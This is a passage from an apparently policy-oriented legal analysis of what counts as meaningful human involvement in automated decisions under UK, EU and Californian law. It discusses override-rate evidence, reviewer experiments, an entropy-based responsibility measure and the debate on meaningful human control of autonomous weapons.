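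The ICO also does not count some automated outcomes as automated decisions, so the question of human involvement does not arise. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and its system rejects the others, the ICO thinks the business has already made the decision and the system only applies a rule. A lettings platform that assesses a person's rental history and behaviour does make an automated decision, because its system evaluates personal information. The distinction is sensible for payment cards but harder to apply to a lender that automatically refuses everyone with an income below £20,000. A human set that rule, but the software applies it to personal information, with little evaluation. If the refusal is not a separate decision by the system, the applicant gets none of the safeguards, however serious the consequences.

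The ICO explains that reviewers often find complex profiles difficult to explain or challenge, so controllers must critically assess how much a decision relies on a profile. This explanation gives Article 22A(2) a purpose, but leaves open how heavily a decision may rely on a profile before the reviewer's involvement is no longer meaningful.

In its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO considered describing the stages of automation in detail and specifying at which of them human involvement is meaningful. This option also included a wider review of technical and organisational measures. The ICO rated it highly for managing risk but poorly for deliverability, and chose to clarify the main concepts instead.

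### Evidence of inconsistent practice

The ICO's impact assessment describes human oversight as inconsistent, but its statistics are hard to interpret. Among organisations that had adopted AI, 84 per cent said they checked automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent reported no oversight. Many of these organisations do not use AI to make decisions about people. The figures are also self-reported, and an organisation could truthfully say it checks outputs even if its staff spend only five seconds on each.

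In another survey, only 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO suggested the figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement and organisations therefore call them "decision support". This explanation may be right, but it assumes organisations classify their systems correctly.

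The ICO's own work on recruitment gives reason for doubt. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, often without realising it (Chambers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common the problem is across the economy, but the finding is more informative than the surveys because the ICO compared what employers did with the legal standard.

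Even the assessment's terminology is inconsistent. It defines automated decision-making as having no meaningful human involvement, then reports that 55 per cent of AI applications in financial services involve automated decision-making and that only 2 per cent are fully autonomous. Both figures can be true under that definition, because a system that is not fully autonomous may still have only a token reviewer. But the underlying Bank of England survey evidently did not apply the legal test, so its 55 per cent cannot be the share of applications that fall under Article 22A.

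The final guidance had not appeared by 13 November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) had reported that the guidance was due in the summer, but the ICO's *Technology* page, a timetable of planned guidance, later gave the date as winter 2026.

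A statutory code of practice will follow, but Arnold & Porter do not expect it to take effect before 2027. The ICO must take the code into account when it enforces the law, so the code will carry more weight than the guidance. In October 2026 the ICO asked companies for evidence about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. It will use the answers for the code.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

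The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect financial fraud, so the bank's scoring software would usually count as high-risk. The duties for such systems did not yet apply in late 2026.

Article 14 of the AI Act, on "human oversight", requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. This also includes being able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the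 necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Much of this resembles the Working Party's description of a reviewer. But a bank can satisfy Article 14 and still make solely automated decisions. Suppose it buys a scoring system with clear instructions, an override function and a stop button, and trains a supervisor to use them. The supervisor watches error rates on a dashboard and could reverse any refusal. If the system refuses 3,000 applicants in a day and the supervisor opens none of their files, no human has taken part in those decisions, even though the system was under human oversight throughout.

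Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns what people can do with a system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR depends on what someone did in an individual case. The two provisions also bind different organisations. Neither the developer's override button nor its certificate of conformity can substitute for a bank's own review of a file. The AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR in place, and recital 10 confirms that people keep their rights concerning solely automated decisions.

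Conversely, a loan officer who studies every application and decides independently keeps the bank's decisions outside Article 22, even if the software has no stop function and its instructions are too poor to satisfy the AI Act.

Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring a review of each case. It covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Before the organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it, with an exception for some police, migration and asylum uses. The second person is therefore not allowed to simply endorse the first one's answer, a safeguard missing from Uber's rule that two employees had to agree. However, the two people only confirm someone's identity, so the decision to arrest that person or refuse them entry could still be automated.

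### Human review in the Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, protects people who work through digital platforms such as Uber. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Its rules on algorithmic management cover systems that "take or support" decisions about these workers, so most of these rules apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. A platform cannot escape those duties by adding a human, whether or not that person's role is nominal.

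Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm. This rule is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exceptions for contracts or consent. It forbids automatic suspensions like those for which the Dutch authority fined Uber.

But Article 10(5) does not describe what that human has to do. Given the directive's purpose, a court would probably require more than an employee who approves every suspension the software proposes, and the GDPR still applies to a decision that an employee has rubber-stamped. The rest of Article 10 is more specific. Staff who oversee the systems need the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act gives reviewers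 such protection, although fear of reprisals is one reason people don't use the authority they formally have.

Under Article 11 ("Human review"), workers can demand an explanation after a decision has been made, discuss the decision with a contact person who has the necessary competence and authority, and ask the platform to review it. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks, with precise reasons. Article 22(3) of the GDPR sets no such deadline for human intervention on request.

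### The proposed amendment of Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would loosen Article 22 without defining human involvement. It would replace the right in Article 22(1) with a statement that significant decisions may be fully automated only in the three situations that are already exceptions. Without the word "right", the paragraph reads more like a conditional permission, so the EU's data protection authorities asked for the prohibition to remain explicit.

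The bigger change is that a solely automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract regardless of whether the controller could have taken it by other means. This would replace the Working Party's strict reading of "necessary", so the bank could rely on the exception even if it had enough loan officers to read every application. The bank would still have to offer human intervention on request.

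Like the British reform, the proposal makes solely automated decisions easier to justify, but it does not define "solely", as the British reform does. Whether a decision with a token human reviewer is solely automated would still depend on guidelines and courts. The question would come up less often, since a bank covered by an exception has little need to prove that a human was involved.

In late 2026 this was still a proposal awaiting negotiations with the European Parliament, and the final wording may differ from the Commission's.

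### California's list of tasks

California's privacy agency completed its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement.

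The regulations then require three things for "human involvement". The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter who rejects every applicant the software marks in red, without opening the applications, fails the second condition even if their manager has given them full authority. The employer must then comply with the rules on automated technology, which include notifying applicants beforehand, explaining the decision on request and, in many cases, letting people opt out. A business can sometimes avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

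This list is easier to apply than the bare word "meaningful", because an employer can check each condition against its procedures and an applicant's lawyer knows what evidence to ask for. But it has no condition on time, so a court would have to infer from the duty to "analyse" that five seconds is too short. It also has no condition on how heavily the human relied on the software, whereas British controllers must at least consider the role of profiling.

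An earlier draft would have filled this second gap by also covering technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example when a reviewer uses a score as a primary factor. The agency dropped this category in 2025. As when the GDPR left out the European Parliament's 2014 wording "predominantly", this made the final rule narrower and easier to avoid, because a business can rely heavily on a score as long as someone properly examines the case.

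### The exact wording

The table shows how each text describes the human's role. It counts "control" only where the word refers to a human's power over a system or decision, so it leaves out "controller".

| Text | Term for the human's part | "Meaningful"? | "Control"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | "human intervention" | No | No |
| Commission's proposed amendment | No new term | No | No |
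| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | "meaningful human involvement" | Yes | No |
| UK rules for the intelligence services | "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence | No | No |
| ICO draft guidance | "meaningful human involvement" and "real human control" | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | "human oversight" | No | No |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | "human oversight" and "human review" | No | No |
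| California's regulations, definition | "human involvement" | No | No |

Only the ICO uses both "involvement" and "control", and it does so in guidance, not legislation. It says that solely automated processes "don't reflect real human control over the end result", but it does not define "control" or make it a separate requirement. The criteria that follow are about meaningful involvement.

The words "meaningful" and "control" appear elsewhere in EU law. Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision. "Meaningful" describes information here, as it does in the GDPR. Recital 27 of the Act describes human oversight in terms of systems that humans can appropriately control and oversee. In the Platform Work Directive, "direction and control" refers to a platform's power over its workers, which helps determine whether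 they are employees.

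## Measuring whether the human changes the decision

A controller that has to prove human involvement will probably start with its override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the software's result. This rate is easy to calculate from decision logs but also easy to misread. Two well-known rates from public services are weaker evidence of rubber-stamping by officials than they seem. In experiments, people have frequently overridden software without making better decisions.

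### Two override rates and their sources

In Poland, advisers at the public employment service could change the category that an algorithm had given a job seeker. They did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to early labour ministry data that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015. The low rate alone would not prove neglect, but the overwork and pressure from managers that the EDPS described are separate evidence of why it was so low.

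The Spanish figure concerns VioGén, the Interior Ministry's system for estimating the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire with the woman, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection she gets. The finding that officers keep the assigned level in 95 per cent of cases comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis by J. Zurita Bayona. It is often credited to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, but Eticas never got access to the ministry's data and took the number from the thesis. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) also traces it to a 2014 study.

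Spanish officials also said that police accept the scores about 95 per cent of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either the officials had fresh data, and the rate had held after a new questionnaire was introduced in 2019, or they were repeating the thesis's figure, which was ten years old. In both cases the figure predates the current system, VioGén-2, whose protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). The instruction places the system mainly under Spain's data protection law for the police, so Article 22 of the GDPR is not the main test of its legality, but VioGén is still a good example of how much an override rate can fail to show.

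At one point Eticas restates the figure as 95 per cent of officers, which is a different claim. A rate of 95 per cent of cases could mean that every officer occasionally raises the score, or that a few often do and the rest never do.

The rules also inflate agreement. Officers can raise a score but cannot lower it, so an officer who thinks it is too high has to leave it unchanged and counts as agreeing. The officer has also already influenced the score by marking each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. Some of these require judgment, such as whether the man has shown signs of extreme jealousy. An officer who is worried about a woman may mark a doubtful indicator as present and then have no reason to raise the score.

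### What high agreement leaves open

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A perfect reviewer would overturn the 50 errors and agree with the rest, for an agreement rate of 95 per cent. A reviewer who overturned 50 decisions at random would have the same rate. On average, this reviewer would correct two or three errors and spoil 47 or 48 good decisions, leaving about 95 errors instead of none.

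Telling the two apart requires knowing how often the reviewer agrees with the software when it is right and when it is wrong. VioGén's record shows how difficult this is. The Star reports that judges reviewed the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed, and that it had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. According to Eticas, 87 to 94 per cent of active cases were at those two levels from 2015 to 2021. Women who were later killed had therefore been rated above low risk much more often than others, so the score is somewhat informative, but it missed more than half of them. Whether the officers also failed depends on what they could have noticed in those 55 cases.

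AlgorithmWatch describes a case with warning signs that an officer could have noticed. In February 2018, a woman in Castellón reported her husband's threats to the police. She had recordings of him saying that they would all end up dead and he would end up in jail. The officer's report rated the risk as low, and a judge relied partly on it when refusing to bar the husband from seeing their two daughters. He killed both girls seven months later. One case cannot show how officers usually behave, and the questionnaire used at the time paid little attention to children. But an auditor would learn more from collecting such files and checking what the officers did with them than from the override rate.

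Outcomes do not always show who was right. If police guard a woman whom they rate at high risk and nothing happens, the rating may have been wrong or the guard may have worked. The police cannot leave a control group of women unprotected to find out which. Similarly, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

Researchers can get around this by planting errors. In a 2023 study that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestions were wrong. A bank could test its loan officers the same way by giving them files with known mistakes, such as a salary entered twice. The test would cover only the kinds of mistake the bank had thought of, but an officer who missed nearly all the planted mistakes could hardly be said to be reviewing the files.

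Changes in the rate can also show when reviewers lack time. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish officers relied on the scores more when the pandemic increased their workload. If the cases had not changed, the extra agreement came from lack of time. A bank could look for the same pattern at the end of a shift or after it cuts staff.

High agreement is therefore a good reason to investigate. The EDPS goes further and recommends that organisations presume a system is operating autonomously when people rely heavily on its recommendations. This is sensible advice for designing safeguards. But as a legal rule it would be unfair to careful reviewers who agree with the software because it is usually right, unless the organisation could rebut the presumption with evidence such as the results of planted-error tests.

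### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first created outcomes that software could predict. In February 2023, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and could return any amount from zero to 300.

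The professionals then acted as employers or lenders. They chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs after seeing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how many sums a chosen applicant had solved or how much that applicant had repaid.

One group of 460 professionals chose without AI. A second group of 477 saw grades from a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and gave better grades to men and Germans. A third group of 474 saw grades from a "fair" model, which left out both characteristics. The researchers told participants who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

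The participants did not follow the fair model any more than the generic one. Even when the model graded one applicant far above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, and tossing a coin would have produced 50 per cent. Their results also failed to improve, as these averages show:

| Participants and model | Chosen without AI | Chosen with AI | Recommended by the AI |
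|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders, generic model (points repaid) | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lenders, fair model (points repaid) | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Employers, generic model (sums solved) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Employers, fair model (sums solved) | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Without AI, these reviewers did no better than picking applicants at random, and with AI they disregarded most of the useful information they could have got from the model. Their override rate would usually be interpreted as a sign that they were very independent.

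The generic model also influenced whom the professionals chose, despite their independence. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model did not remove nationality bias, because participants' own preferences still influenced their choices, and many favoured applicants from their own country.

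So people can reject much of the advice they get and still pass on its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. Oversight training that only warns staff against trusting machines could therefore make aversion worse.

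The experiment probably exaggerates how much the participants lost by not following the models. The researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants and kept no separate group for a final test, so the models may have done better here than they would with new applicants. The participants saw only information that the generic model had used, and only gender and nationality beyond what the fair model used. A real loan officer can phone an employer or ask about a missed payment, and the experiment removed this main advantage of having a person in the process. In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals said they could judge individual circumstances better than AI, but the experiment gave them no chance to show it.

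The interviews also showed that participants saw it as their role to represent their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. Override rates do not capture this. If a bank's software favours the same customers the bank has always favoured, its staff may see nothing to correct.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a different result from an experiment at the University of Washington. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices came to mirror the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants could follow the advice without picking weaker candidates and had little else to base their choices on. That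 may be why they deferred to the software while the bankers in the European experiment did not, and it suggests that a rate measured on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another. The Washington task is also closer to the choice recruiters face, since shortlists often contain several people who could do the job.

### An information-theoretic measure

Override rates count disagreements. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested a measure of how much of the outcome comes from the human alone. The two researchers, both at Tel Aviv University, base it on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. When a system sorts cases into two classes and a human then chooses between two actions, the human's responsibility is:

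Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

X is the human's choice, for example to grant or refuse a loan, and Y is the system's classification of the same case. H(X) is the entropy of the human's choices, or how uncertain an observer would be about the choice before knowing anything else. H(Y) is the same for the system's classifications, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about both together. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the human's choice that remains once the observer knows what the system said. The formulas are:

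H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the probability that the human makes choice x, p(y) is the probability that the system gives classification y, and p(x|y) is the probability of choice x when the system gives classification y. The sums run over all possible choices and classifications. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

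The measure runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the system's output completely determines what the human does, as with a clerk who confirms everything. It is 1 if the human's choices are statistically independent of the output.

Douer and Meyer first calculated what an ideally rational person would do. Such a person combines the system's output with their own observations and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the system is much better than the person at telling the cases apart, the person's own observations should rarely change the decision, so their responsibility is close to zero even if they formally decide every case.

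In two laboratory experiments, participants classified items with the help of systems of differing quality. Their measured responsibility and their own sense of how much they had contributed both correlated strongly with these predictions. The one systematic departure came from people who were poor at the task, who relied too little on a much better system and so took on more responsibility than was good for the results. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment seem to have done something similar.

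This is a problem for the Working Party's standard, which requires a reviewer with actual influence. If the software is better informed, a reviewer who wants the best decisions should usually defer to it, and so will have little influence. A bank can avoid this conflict by giving its reviewers information that the software lacks. A loan officer who learns that the applicant's salary has just doubled has a good reason to depart from the score, and can both influence the decision and improve it. Requiring reviewers to consider all the relevant data therefore improves reviews more than giving them the authority to overrule the software.

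### A reviewer who has influence and makes results worse

Suppose a system decides 1,000 loan applications, granting 500 and refusing 500, and makes 60 errors. A reviewer overturns 25 of the grants and 25 of the refusals, and is right in 20 of these 50 cases. The reviewer removes 20 errors and adds 30, so the total rises from 60 to 70.

The bank still grants 500 loans, because the 25 lost grants and the 25 reversed refusals cancel out. Grants and refusals are equally common, so H(X) is exactly 1 bit. Once an observer knows the system's answer, the reviewer's choice is the same with probability 0.95 and different with probability 0.05. The remaining uncertainty is:

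H(X|Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 ≈ 0.29 bits

Dividing by 1 gives a responsibility of about 0.29, which is not the share of cases the human decided. The measure rises steeply at low override rates because rare and unpredictable overrides add a lot of uncertainty. An override rate of 1 per cent would give about 0.08, and one of 10 per cent about 0.47.

Other reviewers of the same 1,000 applications would score as follows:

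| What the reviewer does | Decisions changed | Errors afterwards | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Overturns 25 of each, 20 of the 50 rightly | 50 | 70 | 0.29 |
| Overturns 25 of each, all rightly | 50 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the system and tosses a coin | About 500 | About 500 | About 1 |
| Reverses every decision | 1,000 | 940 | 0 |

The measure was designed to capture how much the human contributes to the outcome, not how good that contribution is, so it cannot distinguish the reviewer who added ten errors from the one who removed fifty. The reviewer who tosses a coin gets the highest score. The reviewer who reverses every decision gets zero, because anyone who knows the system's answer can predict the reviewer's.

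A loan officer who studies each file and agrees every time scores zero, just like the clerk who never opens one. As a legal test, the measure would share the main weakness of override rates. It is more useful before a system goes into service, when an organisation can estimate how much a person with given skills and information could add. If that estimate is close to zero, adding the person will change few decisions, regardless of their formal role.

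The reviewer who added ten errors would pass the Working Party's test of "meaningful" but fail the EDPS's. For the 50 people concerned, the total matters less than their own outcomes, because the review led to a loan for some and a refusal for others.

### Green's argument against human oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that the law should not rely on human reviewers as its main safeguard. He examined 41 documents: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about two controversial American risk assessment tools.

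His argument starts from the faults of the algorithms. Many of the systems governments use have high error rates or are biased against women, minorities and people on low incomes, even though governments hope software will be more accurate and consistent than officials. Software that follows fixed rules also cannot respond to unusual circumstances. Few people would dispute this, though officials have some of the same faults.

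He then observes that legislators treat human involvement as what makes a risky system acceptable. The GDPR does so by restricting decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems.

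Green's argument depends on his conclusion that, according to the vast majority of research, people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect of them. The Joint Research Centre's later experiment supports him, although its participants failed more by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. The airline passenger data before the CJEU point the other way. Human reviewers caught many errors, finding that at least five out of six flagged people had been flagged wrongly. These reviewers had a narrow question to answer and had to check each match by non-automated means. Green's conclusion is convincing where reviewers have only the information the software had, but it is too broad if it covers every kind of review.

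Green infers that because human oversight fails, policies requiring it do harm. The systems remain flawed, but they gain unearned legitimacy because the agency has complied with the law and the public believes that someone is checking. Vendors and agencies can also blame bad results on the junior official who accepted them.

This step depends on what governments would do without the rule. A nominal reviewer does harm by keeping a flawed system in use if the agency would otherwise have dropped it, but even a weak reviewer may be a small improvement if the agency would otherwise have run the system with nobody involved. The British reform shows that the second possibility is realistic, since Parliament allowed most solely automated decisions. Removing a requirement for human involvement does not by itself lead to closer scrutiny of the software.

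Green proposes replacing trust in individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. That justification would then need public review and approval before the agency could use the system. An employment service might, for example, have to run a trial like the Joint Research Centre's with its own advisers. This would take time and money, and a trial cannot reproduce the pressure of a real caseload. But the service would have to examine whether reviewers change anything before it refused the first claimant, whereas courts usually reach that question years later.

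### Review as contestation and accountability

One reply to Green is that catching errors is only one purpose of human review. Lazcoz and de Hert found two others, contestation and accountability, in the European Commission's explanations of 1990 and 1992. On this view, a claimant has an interest in being heard by someone who can act on facts that could not be entered on the form, even if that person is no more accurate than the software on average.

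Green accepts part of this, writing that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. His criticism concerns human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces its result, so it largely leaves aside the review that a person can request afterwards under Article 22(3). The reply is strongest for that later review, where the person affected can supply the kind of new information that the reviewers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lacked. A later review can also correct human mistakes, including those of the reviewer in the example who wrongly turned grants into refusals.

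The reply is much weaker when a clerk confirms a score before the applicant has heard anything. Applicants cannot contest a decision through a reviewer who never meets them and does not look at the file. If such a review has any value beyond accuracy, that value has to be accountability.

Green's warning about blame is serious here, because a named reviewer can easily become a scapegoat. Whether that happens depends on who has to answer for the decision. The GDPR gives that duty to the controller. When Uber could not show what its risk team had done, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held this against the company, not the employees in Kraków. When the controller has to answer for the decision, a reviewer's written reasons help the person affected see what it was based on and dispute it.

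Eticas recommended something similar for VioGén. Officers would explain in writing why they accept a score as well as why they raise it. The court would receive the explanation with the score, so a judge considering a restraining order could see whether the officer had thought about the threats or had only passed on the score.

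## Meaningful human control of weapons compared with meaningful human involvement

Campaigners began asking for "meaningful human control" of weapons in 2013 to rule out operators who approve a computer's targets within seconds. In 2017 the Working Party asked for meaningful oversight of automated decisions to rule out similar approvals, such as a clerk confirming a bank's automated refusals just as quickly. Under both standards the person needs information, time, authority and competence. But meaningful human involvement requires someone to assess each person's case, which some definitions of meaningful human control do not require.

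### The demand for control over individual attacks

The British organisation Article 36 campaigns against harm from weapons. It is named after a provision in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In March 2012 it called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. In *Killer Robots* (2013), it made the ban part of a wider demand that international law require states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control.

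A ban on "fully autonomous" robots covers only the weapons that fit that definition, so states must first agree on what the term means, whereas an obligation to keep control can apply to any weapon. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* later argued that the most useful starting point was the kind of human control people consider necessary.

The 2013 paper responded to British policy. The government had promised that its weapons would always remain under human control. According to IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines*, Thomas Nash, the organisation's director, called this an important commitment but warned that the country might drift into accepting fully autonomous weapons unless the government explained what the promise meant. In a briefing on British policy, Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" control had to be more than a person pressing a button when a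 computer prompts them.

The Working Party faced a very similar problem with "solely" in the GDPR. A person who adds nothing would satisfy a literal reading of both the GDPR and the British promise of "human control". The word "meaningful" excludes that person but gives little idea of what the person must do instead.

Others soon used the phrase without the words "individual attacks". *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that the phrase could then refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or each attack. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), applied it to the selection and engagement of targets.

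Whether control is required over the system as a whole or over each attack matters when a weapon operates for a long time. A commander might send armed drones to patrol a border for a week. The commander has chosen the area, knows how the drones behave and can recall them, so the system as a whole is arguably under control. But if a drone fires at a lorry while the commander is asleep, nobody has controlled that attack.

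### What control requires of people and weapons

Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, turned the phrase into a list for a meeting of government experts in Geneva. Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, had developed the ideas with the political scientist Heather Roff. The list has four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
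- timely human judgment and action, with the possibility of timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

The first element concerns the weapon itself. If a missile sometimes leaves its planned area for reasons nobody understands, even a well-informed and conscientious operator cannot control where it strikes. The Working Party set no comparable condition for a bank's software, because a loan officer who receives an erratic score can ignore it and decide from the applicant's file.

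*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, examined how people use existing weapons, many of which are partly automated. It identified three essential components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that control is effective.

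A person can meet this standard before the weapon reaches its target. A sailor who launches a homing missile at a warship may be unable to steer it afterwards, but can still know what the target is, how the missile finds it and whether a ferry is nearby. If control required steering a weapon until impact, even an ordinary artillery shell would not be under human control.

Horowitz and Scharre did not present their analysis as an argument for a new legal rule. In a statement to the Geneva talks, CNAS (2015) left open whether the concept was useful or necessary and whether states should adopt it. Article 36 wanted a new obligation, so people who use the term "meaningful human control" may disagree about whether existing law is enough.

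### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more abstract definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control their actions if they act through a process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people and machines, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

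The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If soldiers in a targeted position surrender, that is a decisive reason not to fire. A weapon that keeps attacking fails to track that reason, even if an operator is at the controls. A system may track it without any operator present if it reliably stops attacking when soldiers surrender.

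The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and its possible effects. They must also be able to see that others could legitimately hold them responsible. Moral philosophers reason the same way about a drunk driver who can no longer brake in time. The driver is responsible for the crash because they earlier chose to drink and then drive.

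Both conditions move attention away from the person operating the weapon. An operator who approves every target without understanding the system does not satisfy the tracing condition, but an engineer or a commander might. This suits modern weapons, because many people's choices determine what a weapon does. It also risks letting an organisation name a suitably informed executive and leave the people who use the system every day without time or training.

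Whether a system meets the tracking condition depends heavily on which human reasons are relevant. In war, a commander may want to destroy a bridge quickly, while the law requires the attack to wait until a refugee column has crossed. In welfare, a finance ministry may want to cut spending, while a claimant needs money for rent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant moral reasons, not just the user's wishes, so a system that carries out an unjust order does not automatically pass. Someone must decide which reasons should prevail before anyone can test the system.

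### Why some states use other words

The United States has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. American officials have argued that no single level of control suits every weapon, and that an automated weapon may carry out a commander's intentions more accurately than one guided by hand. A commander can exercise judgment when planning an attack, whereas "control" might suggest that somebody must supervise the weapon until it strikes.

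The British government chose the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, which gives British campaigners' reaction, the government accepts that systems that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement would be unacceptable. The campaigners welcomed this but thought the policy lacked detail. The Working Party also uses the word "involvement", but "context-appropriate" makes the amount required depend on the situation.

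The objection to "appropriate" is that the state using a weapon can usually decide for itself what is appropriate. "Meaningful" has much the same weakness. Amoroso and Tamburrini note in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that states agreed only that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about what it requires.

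States tried to combine the terms in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". They debated its meaning in September 2025, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported. At the same session, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the draft text.

### The talks after November 2026

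The main talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari called this a significant diplomatic breakthrough that left key questions unresolved. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

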